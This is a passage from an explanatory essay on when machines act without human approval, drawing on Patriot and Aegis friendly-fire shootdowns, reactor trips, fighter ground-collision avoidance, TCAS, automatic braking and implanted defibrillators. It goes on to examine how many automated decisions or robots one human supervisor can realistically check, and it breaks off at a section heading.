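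A longer wait would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that the computer would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had done little to teach them to recognise false alarms.

The inquiry describes the crew as launching the missile, so in its version of events people made the decision, though some accounts imply that the battery fired by itself. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the contributory factors, and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", but here the word means that the battery was working without its usual links to headquarters. Hawley raises slight doubt about the crew's role by implying that Patriot units were generally in automatic mode at the time, but he doesn't say which mode this battery was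 using.

The American investigation took a similar view, finding that the crew had followed their rules and were not negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a release carried by DVIDS, the US military's media service. If that is right, the crew killed two allied airmen while following the procedure correctly. McCarthy, who analysed the case in an MIT thesis, concluded that a system like this needs a backup way to identify aircraft and a way to end an engagement after launch.

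### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any shot. They told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode. A launcher on standby can't fire until someone brings it to ready, so the order added an approval step to a system that otherwise fired by default.

On 2 April a Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The tactical director, the officer supervising engagements at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor flew toward the false track, turned on its seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier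 Kitty Hawk, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

On this account, the director was in the loop without knowing it, and approved a shot while he thought he was keeping his options open. Hawley says the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An approval step doesn't protect anyone if the operator doesn't know that his action counts as approval.

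US Central Command gave a different account. According to its summary, in a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make the launch a deliberate approval based on a false track. The accounts differ on what the officer intended, but in both, the missile left the launcher because a person gave an order.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough information to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. If the board was right, there was still time to veto the engagement after launch, but nobody did.

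### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence units shared too little information. It also criticised crews' reliance on a "largely automatic" protocol and on software they had learned to trust. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. About 60 Patriot units were watching those flights and may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. The board recommended more operator control, with new displays, software and training to support it.

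Two of the eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Measured per coalition flight, the rate was about one in 20,000. The rate per flight would matter to a pilot deciding whether to fly near a Patriot battery, but the rate per engagement should matter more to an operator judging whether a target is really an enemy.

Hawley puts much of the blame on the Army's confidence after 1991. The Army had cut training and put less experienced people on the crews, although he had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded operators' skill at keeping track of aircraft. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a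 poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He says the Army has since taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but that similar errors still occurred in operational tests during unexpected events.

After the second shoot-down, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, immediately reversed the default by forbidding any launch without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this rule to be practical. No more ballistic missiles came, so the war provided no test of whether an approval would have arrived in time.

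### Shots that people approved

Patriot's ability to fire without approval was not the whole problem, because the same mistake can happen when a person decides to fire. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes had Aegis, but her captain made the decision to fire. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and his crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The aircraft was actually an Airbus climbing on a scheduled flight to Dubai.

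The US Navy's inquiry found that the Vincennes's computers had recorded the airliner's climb correctly. Members of the crew misread or misreported what was on their displays, and the captain acted on the wrong altitude they gave him. In the Tornado case, by contrast, the Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification from the computer. The Vincennes's captain also had more time than the Patriot crew, since the airliner had taken off about seven minutes before it was hit.

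*Meaning-less Human Control*, a survey of automation in air defence, examines the Vincennes and Patriot cases and the later shootdowns of two airliners, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. Iran said that the operator in the Tehran case mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without the required permission from his superiors. A rule that someone must approve each shot is a weaker safeguard than a machine that can't fire without approval.

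Aegis was involved in another mistaken shot in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg was helping to protect the carrier Harry S. Truman from Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18s that were coming in to land on the carrier. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the first jet's two crew members watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. Both crew members survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

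The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network American units use to share aircraft positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system showed the two jets as "unknown". IFF, which identifies friendly aircraft, was also faulty, and the people on watch didn't know. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

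The Navy's investigation blamed the captain's decision to shoot. It found the decision wrong given the information he had, but accepted that earlier failures had left him with a poor picture of the situation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that subordinates didn't challenge a mistake strongly enough. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults, including an IFF problem that it also found on other ships.

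So approval alone doesn't prevent these errors. The Tornado and Gettysburg crews both lacked a working IFF reply and a good picture of friendly traffic, and a person who must approve a shot has little to go on if the same faulty data feeds both the computer and the display. But these cases can't show that approval is useless, because investigators study the shots that people wrongly allowed, and a false alarm that an operator declined rarely produces a report.

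### The case for firing by default

The argument for automatic fire is strongest in a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive at once. If 20 missiles have to be engaged within a minute and an operator needs 5 seconds to approve each shot, 8 get through even if nobody makes a mistake. Despite his criticism of Patriot, Hawley accepts that defence against large numbers of ballistic missiles requires a high degree of automation. He warns that operators can also trust a system too little and restrict it when it should be left to act automatically.

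Patriot's record in 2003 supports part of this case. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It counted eight of these engagements as successful interceptions and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Nine of Patriot's eleven engagements were against real missiles, so automatic fire does less harm than holding fire unless a mistaken shot does more than 4.5 times as much harm as failing to fire at a real missile. This estimate is generous to automatic fire, because real threats may have made up a smaller share of all alarms, including those at which nobody fired.

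The targets were also fairly easy. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *Patriots hold your applause* (2003), pointed out that Patriot had faced slower missiles than the Scuds of 1991 and had failed against low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board agreed that the missiles were slower, but argued that their short range and the wish to intercept them high up, in case they carried chemical warheads, made the task harder. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long public dispute over how well Patriot did against the Scuds, in which Army studies and two MIT scientists reached conflicting conclusions.

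A weapon that fires by default can also fail to fire. The Register (2004), citing a report by congressional auditors, recounts that in February 1991 a software fault stopped a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from engaging an incoming Scud. The Scud killed 28 people. The supervisors could not have prevented this with a veto, because a veto can only stop an action that the machine proposes.

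A battery that fires by default can act faster than one that waits for approval, but neither can intercept rockets once it runs out of missiles. In October 2023, Hamas overwhelmed Iron Dome by firing thousands of cheap rockets at Israel, according to The Conway Daily Sun.

The nine Iraqi missiles came over 30 days, far too few to saturate the defences. Each one left little time to respond, which is a good reason to let the computer handle ballistic missiles. It is a much weaker reason to use the same settings for self-defence against anything that resembles an anti-radiation missile, when almost everything in the sky is friendly. A battery could fire by default at ballistic missiles and wait for approval against everything else, but it could still fire by default on a false ballistic missile track like the one in the F/A-18 case.

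## Civil and protective systems that act without asking

Outside the military, engineers have usually let machines act by default when a mistaken action does far less harm than failing to act when needed. The systems below can all act without prior human approval.

| System | What it measures | What triggers it | What it does | Can a person stop it? | How control returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
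| Reactor trip | Power, pressure, temperature, water level | Readings past a limit on enough channels | Drops the control rods | Not once the rods fall | Operators reset the breakers and restart |
| Fighter ground collision avoidance | The aircraft's path against a terrain map | The last moment at which a pull-up still works | Rolls level and pulls up | Yes, with an override | Automatically, once the aircraft is clear |
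| TCAS with the Airbus autopilot function | Distance and height of nearby aircraft | A close approach predicted within 15 to 35 seconds | Climbs, descends or levels off | Yes, by taking over manually | The autopilot heads back to the selected altitude |
| Automatic emergency braking | Distance and closing speed | An imminent collision | Brakes | Usually, by steering or accelerating | The driver drives on |
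| Automatic train protection | Speed and distance to the next stopping point | Speed too high to stop in time | Brakes | Not until the train has slowed or stopped | The driver resets the system |
| Implanted defibrillator | Heart rhythm | A fast rhythm that outlasts a set delay | Paces or shocks the heart | Not the patient; a clinician can suspend it | The device goes back to monitoring |

### Reactors and the vote of four channels

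A reactor trip is an emergency shutdown. Control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, drop into the core and stop the reaction within seconds. In a common American design described in the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, electric drives hold the rods up. When the protection system detects an unsafe condition, it opens the circuit breakers that supply the drives, and the rods fall. The rods also fall if the drives lose power for any other reason, so engineers call the design fail-safe.

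Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* traces the signal from the instruments to the breakers. A bistable, an electronic switch that flips when a reading crosses its limit, operates relays in two separate sets of logic circuits. If enough relays have operated, each set cuts the voltage that holds its breaker closed. According to the NRC, each quantity is measured by two to four instruments that are electrically isolated and physically separated, and either set of logic can trip the reactor without the other.

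A reactor protection system usually needs more than one instrument to signal a problem before it trips the reactor, because otherwise every broken sensor would cause a shutdown. It doesn't need all of them to agree, since one broken sensor could then prevent a shutdown that the plant needed. The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008) describes a common compromise, in which any two channels out of four trip the reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes another, known as "one out of two taken twice", which puts two water-level sensors in each of two groups and requires at least one from each group to signal low water.

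Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of signalling a fault when there is none and a 1% chance of missing a real one, and that the channels fail independently.

| Arrangement | Trips without a fault | Fails to trip in a real fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two channels | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both of two channels | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| One out of two, taken twice | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,000 |
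| Two out of four | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 250,000 |

Four channels can make both errors rare, whereas a designer with only two has to choose which one to make rare. The four-channel voting rule is biased towards shutting down. Technicians can also take one channel out of service for testing and leave the other three to vote two out of three, in which case each error has a chance of about 1 in 3,400.

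These figures depend heavily on the channels failing independently. In February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, both trip breakers failed to open on an automatic signal because the same poorly maintained part had stuck in each. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later, using a separate mechanism in the breakers. Four perfect sensors would not have prevented the failure, because the fault was in the breakers, which act only after the sensor votes are counted.

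Operators can always trip a reactor themselves, but they can't stop the rods once they start falling. To restart the reactor, they have to find the cause of the trip, close the breakers and withdraw the rods, even if the readings have returned to normal. A trip stops the chain reaction, but it is safe only if the cooling works, because radioactive decay in the fuel still produces some 6% of full power just after shutdown. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors tripped correctly when the earthquake struck, but three cores melted after the tsunami knocked out their cooling.

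### Fighters that pull up at the last moment

A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented, or concentrate on a target for too long. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16s in late 2014, is meant to prevent these crashes. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment when recovery is still possible, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

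A rough calculation shows how late that is. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses 125 metres of height every second. A 5g pull curves its path along a circle about 1.6 km in radius, so it loses about 210 metres while levelling out. If it first needs a second to roll upright, the whole recovery takes about 340 metres. From 1,000 metres up, the pilot therefore has about five seconds to start recovering before the system acts.

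The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system reverses the usual order of a veto. The pilot has the whole dive to recover before the system acts, and any competent recovery makes its action unnecessary. The pilot can override the system but rarely needs to, because it waits until almost any conscious pilot would already have pulled up.

The developers built in this delay by ranking their requirements. The first was to do no harm, so the system must not put a safe aircraft into danger, for instance by acting on bad navigation data. The second was not to impede the pilot, who may have to fly low through valleys or dive at a target. Avoiding the collision came third, since a system that interrupted legitimate flying would annoy pilots, who might then turn it off. Under this ranking, the developers accepted that the system would miss some preventable crashes so that it would raise very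 few false alarms.

Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* describes how the system works on the newer F-35A. It first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't respond, it temporarily takes control, steers away from the ground and then gives control back. Lockheed Martin describes an F-16 case in which a student from an Arizona Air National Guard training squadron passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began the recovery, and he came round and pulled harder to complete it. He later visited the test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base that had proved the system. A U.S. Air Force account of the visit mentions a 2001 crash that killed a major from that squadron and a photographer, in a jet without the system.

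Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, and Lockheed Martin's still describes the June 2019 F-35 rollout as a plan. U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the F-16 system is still being expanded and upgraded, but gives no total. Thirteen pilots is therefore best read as a minimum. The individual cases are fairly convincing, because the system acts so late that few of these pilots could have recovered by themselves. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but the count of saves can't confirm that figure.

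### Airliners that order their pilots to climb or descend

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns airline crews about nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, orders them to climb, descend or level off. It works independently of air traffic control. A unit in each aircraft queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses their replies to calculate distance, height and closing speed.

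TCAS mostly measures danger in seconds, by a quantity called tau:

tau = distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets flying towards each other at a combined 900 knots have a tau (distance divided by closing speed) of 35 seconds when they are 8.75 nautical miles apart. In the FAA manual for TCAS II, the version on large airliners, the tau thresholds for alerts vary with altitude. The crew gets a traffic advisory, which shows them where to look, at 20 to 48 seconds, and a resolution advisory, which orders them to act, at 15 to 35 seconds. TCAS makes a similar calculation for height and gives an order only if both results indicate danger.

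If TCAS used tau alone, it would miss an aircraft that drifts closer slowly. When two aircraft are one mile apart and closing at 10 knots, tau is six minutes, but a small turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also uses fixed distances, and it can give an order when an aircraft is closer than these, however slowly it is approaching. When both aircraft have the system, their units coordinate by radio so that they don't tell both crews to climb. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it gives no orders within about 1,000 feet of the ground.

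The pilot should begin to respond within 5 seconds, or 2.5 seconds if TCAS strengthens or reverses its order. Since the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, international rules have given TCAS orders priority over any conflicting instruction from a controller. A crew may refuse an order if following it would be unsafe, or if they can see the other aircraft and keep clear, but they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. When TCAS announces "clear of conflict", the crew returns to the path the controller gave them.

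Standard TCAS keeps a human in the loop but leaves unusually little room for human judgement, because pilots are expected to obey it at once. FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS would prevent more than 90% of the near-collisions that would otherwise occur, while causing a few new ones. That estimate assumes that pilots respond as intended.

Pilots often don't follow the orders they get from TCAS, the airborne collision-avoidance system. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 orders that lasted at least 8 seconds, using a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace that covered more than nine million flight hours. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski) reports that pilots followed only 38% of the orders on a strict measure. Pilots did much better when compliance was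 measured 12 seconds after the order, but they still flew almost a third of the orders incorrectly.

The strict measure is somewhat unfair to pilots. If an aircraft in level flight is ordered to descend at 1,500 feet a minute, a pilot who responds as expected, after exactly 5 seconds and at a quarter of a g, needs another 3.1 seconds to reach that rate and would fail a check at 8 seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that allows for this. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, which summarises a 2021 edition of the study, gives the share of correct responses as 58.7%. But crews correctly followed only about a third of the orders to climb or descend, where a mistake is most dangerous. FlightGlobal reports that opposite reactions to these orders reached 22%. Correct responses left more vertical distance between the aircraft.

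Airbus developed an autopilot function that carries out collision-avoidance orders. According to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023), the company wanted to avoid excessive or incorrect reactions by crews. The traffic advisory arms the function. If an order follows, the autopilot changes the climb or descent rate just enough to comply. Once the aircraft is clear, it heads back towards the altitude the crew had selected. The crew is on the loop in this mode and can return to the manual procedure at any time.

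Evidence for the function is encouraging but limited. *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)*, a 2011 exercise by the European air traffic research programme SESAR, found that automatic response cut the delay to no more than four seconds. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of cases when an order came, which measures their trust in the function rather than its safety. Only about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft operated with the function in September 2021, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*.

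An autopilot that follows every TCAS order will also follow false ones, issued when no conflict exists, unless the crew intervenes. The European regulator, EASA (2017), noted that air traffic services had reported a number of false orders since 2012, mainly on A320-family aircraft, and that others may have gone unrecorded. TCAS also commonly issues orders when two aircraft are converging but one is about to level off at its assigned height, because TCAS has no information about the planned level-off. Airbus reduces the number of such orders with another automatic function, which slows the climb or descent as soon as a traffic advisory appears.

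### Brakes on roads and railways

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or both to measure the distance to an obstacle and how fast the car is approaching it. The car typically warns the driver first, then brakes if a collision is imminent. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary one needs about 43 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 0.9g, so it can start braking as late as 1.6 seconds before impact. That is less than the average time drivers took to respond in the takeover studies, so asking the driver for approval would be pointless.

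The best measurement of automatic emergency braking's effect comes from a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) linked equipment records for some 98 million vehicles to police reports of 21.2 million crashes. It found that cars with the system had 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle in front, and that the reduction grew from 46% in the oldest models to 52% in newer ones. This wasn't a randomised trial, and newer cars differ in other ways, but a gap this large is unlikely to come entirely from better drivers.

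The effect was much smaller for pedestrians and others outside a vehicle. NHTSA reports a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with them. The difference is understandable, since a car ahead is large and usually stays in its lane, while a pedestrian is small, may be in the dark and can step into the road at the last moment.

Carmakers have voluntarily made automatic emergency braking standard on almost all new cars, but a federal rule from May 2024 would require it to perform better. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.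 The carmakers' main trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and its president said that it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The court put the case on hold while the government reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the rule's deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* identifies the document as a notice of proposed rulemaking, so the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although some trade outlets reported the extension as a decision. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

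Automatic braking is harder at high speed partly because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car at twice the speed has to start braking four times as far away, where the obstacle is harder to identify and has more time to move aside. Stricter requirements can therefore lead to more false alarms unless the sensors also improve.

Few good figures exist on how often cars brake automatically when nothing is in the way. For heavy trucks, Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports an investigation, open since May 2023, into 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks braked without an obstacle. Some came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Other truckers have blamed false braking on overpass shadows and guardrails on curves. The complaints don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many false activations drivers didn't report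 or how many times the brakes prevented a crash.

Trains have had automatic brakes for much longer. The problem is simpler for them because a train can't leave its track and the signalling system determines where it has to stop. In modern automatic train protection, equipment on the track or a radio link sends the train its speed limits and the distance to its next stopping point. A computer on board continually calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time. If the driver exceeds that speed and ignores a warning, the computer applies the brakes, and the driver can't release them until the train has slowed enough or stopped. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 km to stop, so a driver who brakes only after seeing the danger often can't stop in time.

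The US Congress required a version called positive train control in 2008, after a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Railways finished installing it on the required lines at the end of 2020. By then, the National Transportation Safety Board had identified 154 accidents since 1969, with more than 300 deaths, that the system could have prevented. This count relies on investigators' judgement about past accidents, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of cars with and without automatic brakes.

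### Defibrillators that waited longer

An implanted defibrillator is a small device under the skin with wires into the heart. If it detects a dangerously fast rhythm, it sends either a burst of rapid pacing pulses, which can restore a normal beat painlessly, or a strong electric shock. Patients consent when a surgeon implants the device. They can't be asked again before a shock, because the most dangerous rhythm, ventricular fibrillation, causes unconsciousness within seconds and death within minutes. A clinician can suspend the therapy with a magnet or change the settings, but nobody will do so in an emergency away from hospital.

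An implanted defibrillator detects danger mainly by heart rate. Its shocks are meant to treat disturbances in the heart's lower chambers, but a fast heartbeat from a harmless cause such as exercise, or from a disturbance in the upper chambers, can also trigger them. Needless shocks are painful and frightening, and may damage the heart. For years doctors nevertheless set the devices to act within a second or two because they assumed delay was dangerous.

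The MADIT-RIT trial tested that assumption. In *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups that differed only in device settings, and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. All the patients were at high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but had not yet had one.

| Setting | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 beats a minute | 250 or more | Patients with needless therapy | Patients who died |
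| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 1 second | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | Record only | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | Treat after 60 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds | 5% | 4.3% |

Allowing for how long each patient stayed in the trial, the high-rate setting reduced the risk of a first needless therapy by 79% and the risk of death by 55%. The delayed setting reduced these risks by 76% and 44%, though its reduction in deaths could have been chance (p = 0.06). Only 71 patients died in all, so the size of either setting's effect on deaths is uncertain.

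Waiting helped mainly because many fast rhythms end by themselves. The share of patients treated for dangerous rhythms also fell, from 22% in the conventional group to 9% and 6% in the others, yet fewer patients died. Many treatments that doctors had counted as correct must therefore have been unnecessary. The delay also gave the device more heartbeats to analyse before it acted. It is less clear why deaths fell, but one explanation is that pacing or shocks can themselves harm a weak heart or set off a worse rhythm. A later trial with longer detection times, ADVANCE III, found 37% fewer therapies but no significant difference in deaths. The evidence that waiting prevents needless therapy is much stronger than the evidence that it saves lives.

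In the delayed setting, the machine waited longer when the case was less urgent. A patient whose heart beats 180 times a minute is often conscious and can usually tolerate a minute's delay, while one at 250 may have only seconds. The machine used the extra time, since no person was in a position to do so.

### Why these machines can act by default

The systems that work best have a narrow trigger and respond to a physical threat that instruments can measure directly. In the earlier model, both features raise p, the chance that the threat is real. These systems also act briefly and end in a known safe state, which keeps F, the harm from a false alarm, low.

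F, the harm from a false alarm, has to include what people do afterwards. An unneeded pull-up takes a second or two of a fighter pilot's time, which is trivial compared with a crash. If that were the only harm, Auto GCAS should act far earlier than it does. But if unneeded pull-ups led pilots to switch the system off, F would also include every later crash it could have prevented.

Automatic braking on heavy trucks fits the pattern less well. The threat is physical and the action is brief, but a hard stop isn't always safe for a vehicle of 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes). *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an opinion article in Land Line, a magazine published by a truckers' association that opposes the mandate, describes a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway that made a truck jackknife and nearly crash into the median. The association also points out that liquid moves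 inside a tanker, so a tanker stops differently from a trailer full of paper towels. One anecdote doesn't prove that automatic braking makes trucks more dangerous overall, since it may also prevent crashes with cars that truck drivers fail to notice. But the sensible trigger for a truck depends on its load and the road surface, which makers of passenger cars can largely ignore.

A defibrillator doesn't fit completely either, because a needless shock harms the patient. It is still worth having, since failing to shock can kill the patient, and the longer delays in MADIT-RIT raised p by letting harmless episodes end first. A system can therefore lack one of the four features if the others make up for it. Patriot had less to compensate with in 2003, because its trigger was broad and a mistaken interception could kill an aircrew.

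The pattern also reflects hindsight, because engineers have spent decades correcting these systems. Early versions of TCAS gave so many unnecessary orders that designers revised the logic several times. They also replaced the order "adjust vertical speed" with "level off", because pilots sometimes adjusted it the wrong way. Doctors regarded the conventional defibrillator settings as safe until a trial compared them with settings that were slower to act. The automatic trim on the Boeing 737 MAX responded to a measured angle and moved the tail for only a few seconds at a time, so it seemed to fit the pattern until a faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly.

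## Approving many machine decisions

Human approval, the obvious precaution for an action as grave as a missile strike, catches mistakes only if the person has time to look for them. A computer can produce requests for approval much faster than anyone can judge them.

Suppose an analyst needs 90 seconds to check each request properly, and can therefore check at most 40 an hour. If 50 requests arrive each hour, the queue grows by ten an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 requests are waiting, and the last of them is two hours from a decision. To keep up, the analyst has to cut each check to 72 seconds. An approval after 72 seconds looks the same in the log as one after 90, so managers may not notice that the checking has got worse.

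Queues also form well before the analyst runs out of time, because requests don't arrive evenly spaced. If they arrive at random and the analyst is busy for a share b of the time, the average wait before a 90-second check begins is:

wait = 90 seconds × b ÷ 2(1 − b)

| Requests an hour | Share of time busy | Average wait before the check begins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 30 | 75% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
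| 36 | 90% | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 50 | More than all of it | Grows for as long as the requests keep coming |

A veto system carries out actions even if the analyst hasn't checked them. At 50 requests an hour, an analyst who spends 90 seconds on each can check at most 40, so at least ten actions an hour go ahead unchecked. The analyst is out of the loop for those ten, although the organisation would probably describe all 50 as supervised.

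### How many machines one person can handle

Robotics researchers have a formula for this limit. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work by itself before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and on the interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it going again:

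fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

A drone that flies alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention takes up a tenth of its operator's time. The fan-out is therefore 9 ÷ 1 + 1, or ten drones.

Olsen and Goodrich describe some problems with using this number. Slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to get stuck, but usually makes it less useful. Each extra robot also gives the operator more to remember, so interaction takes longer as the fleet grows. In an approval system, operators spend most of the interaction time thinking, which is hard to measure because nobody can see when an operator starts to think about a particular robot.

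The formula assumes that a person attends to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding the time a vehicle spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits an average of one minute, the fan-out drops from ten to 5.5. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything.

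Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 volunteers, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, using one of four versions of the software. In three versions, the operator had to arm and fire the weapons. In the fourth, the computer did both unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Most of the delay came from problems that operators hadn't noticed. These waited an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for problems in a queue. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by 36% to 67%. The reduction was smallest in the veto version, so letting the computer act by default helped, but operators still failed to notice drones that needed a new plan.

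The volunteers struggled most with a version that recommended schedule changes to ease their workload. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so these comparisons are tentative.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators' performance fell markedly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the analyst with 30 requests an hour is overloaded and should get no more than 28.

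*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people managed, which suggests that planners still tend to be too optimistic. The paper separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit, but an operator who doesn't trust it will check it sooner and so handle fewer robots.

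The number of machines one person controls varies widely with what the person has to do. In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person controlled between one and 12 aircraft or between one and eight ground vehicles. In field exercises that ended in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA had one person command a swarm of more than 100 small drones and ground robots. The commander gave orders to groups of robots and didn't approve each one's movements, so the size of the swarm is weak evidence of how many separate decisions a person can check.

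Robotaxis are closer to an approval system, because a car that is unsure what to do asks a remote assistant. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, said in November 2023 that its cars received remote help 2–4% of the time and that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At 3%, the original formula gives a fan-out of 33, so the number of cars per assistant was about half to two-thirds of the theoretical limit. These figures are Cruise's own and leave out other support staff, and the company has since closed its robotaxi service. Delays matter less for a robotaxi than for an air-defence crew, because the car can usually stop while it waits for an answer.

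### When the recommendation is wrong

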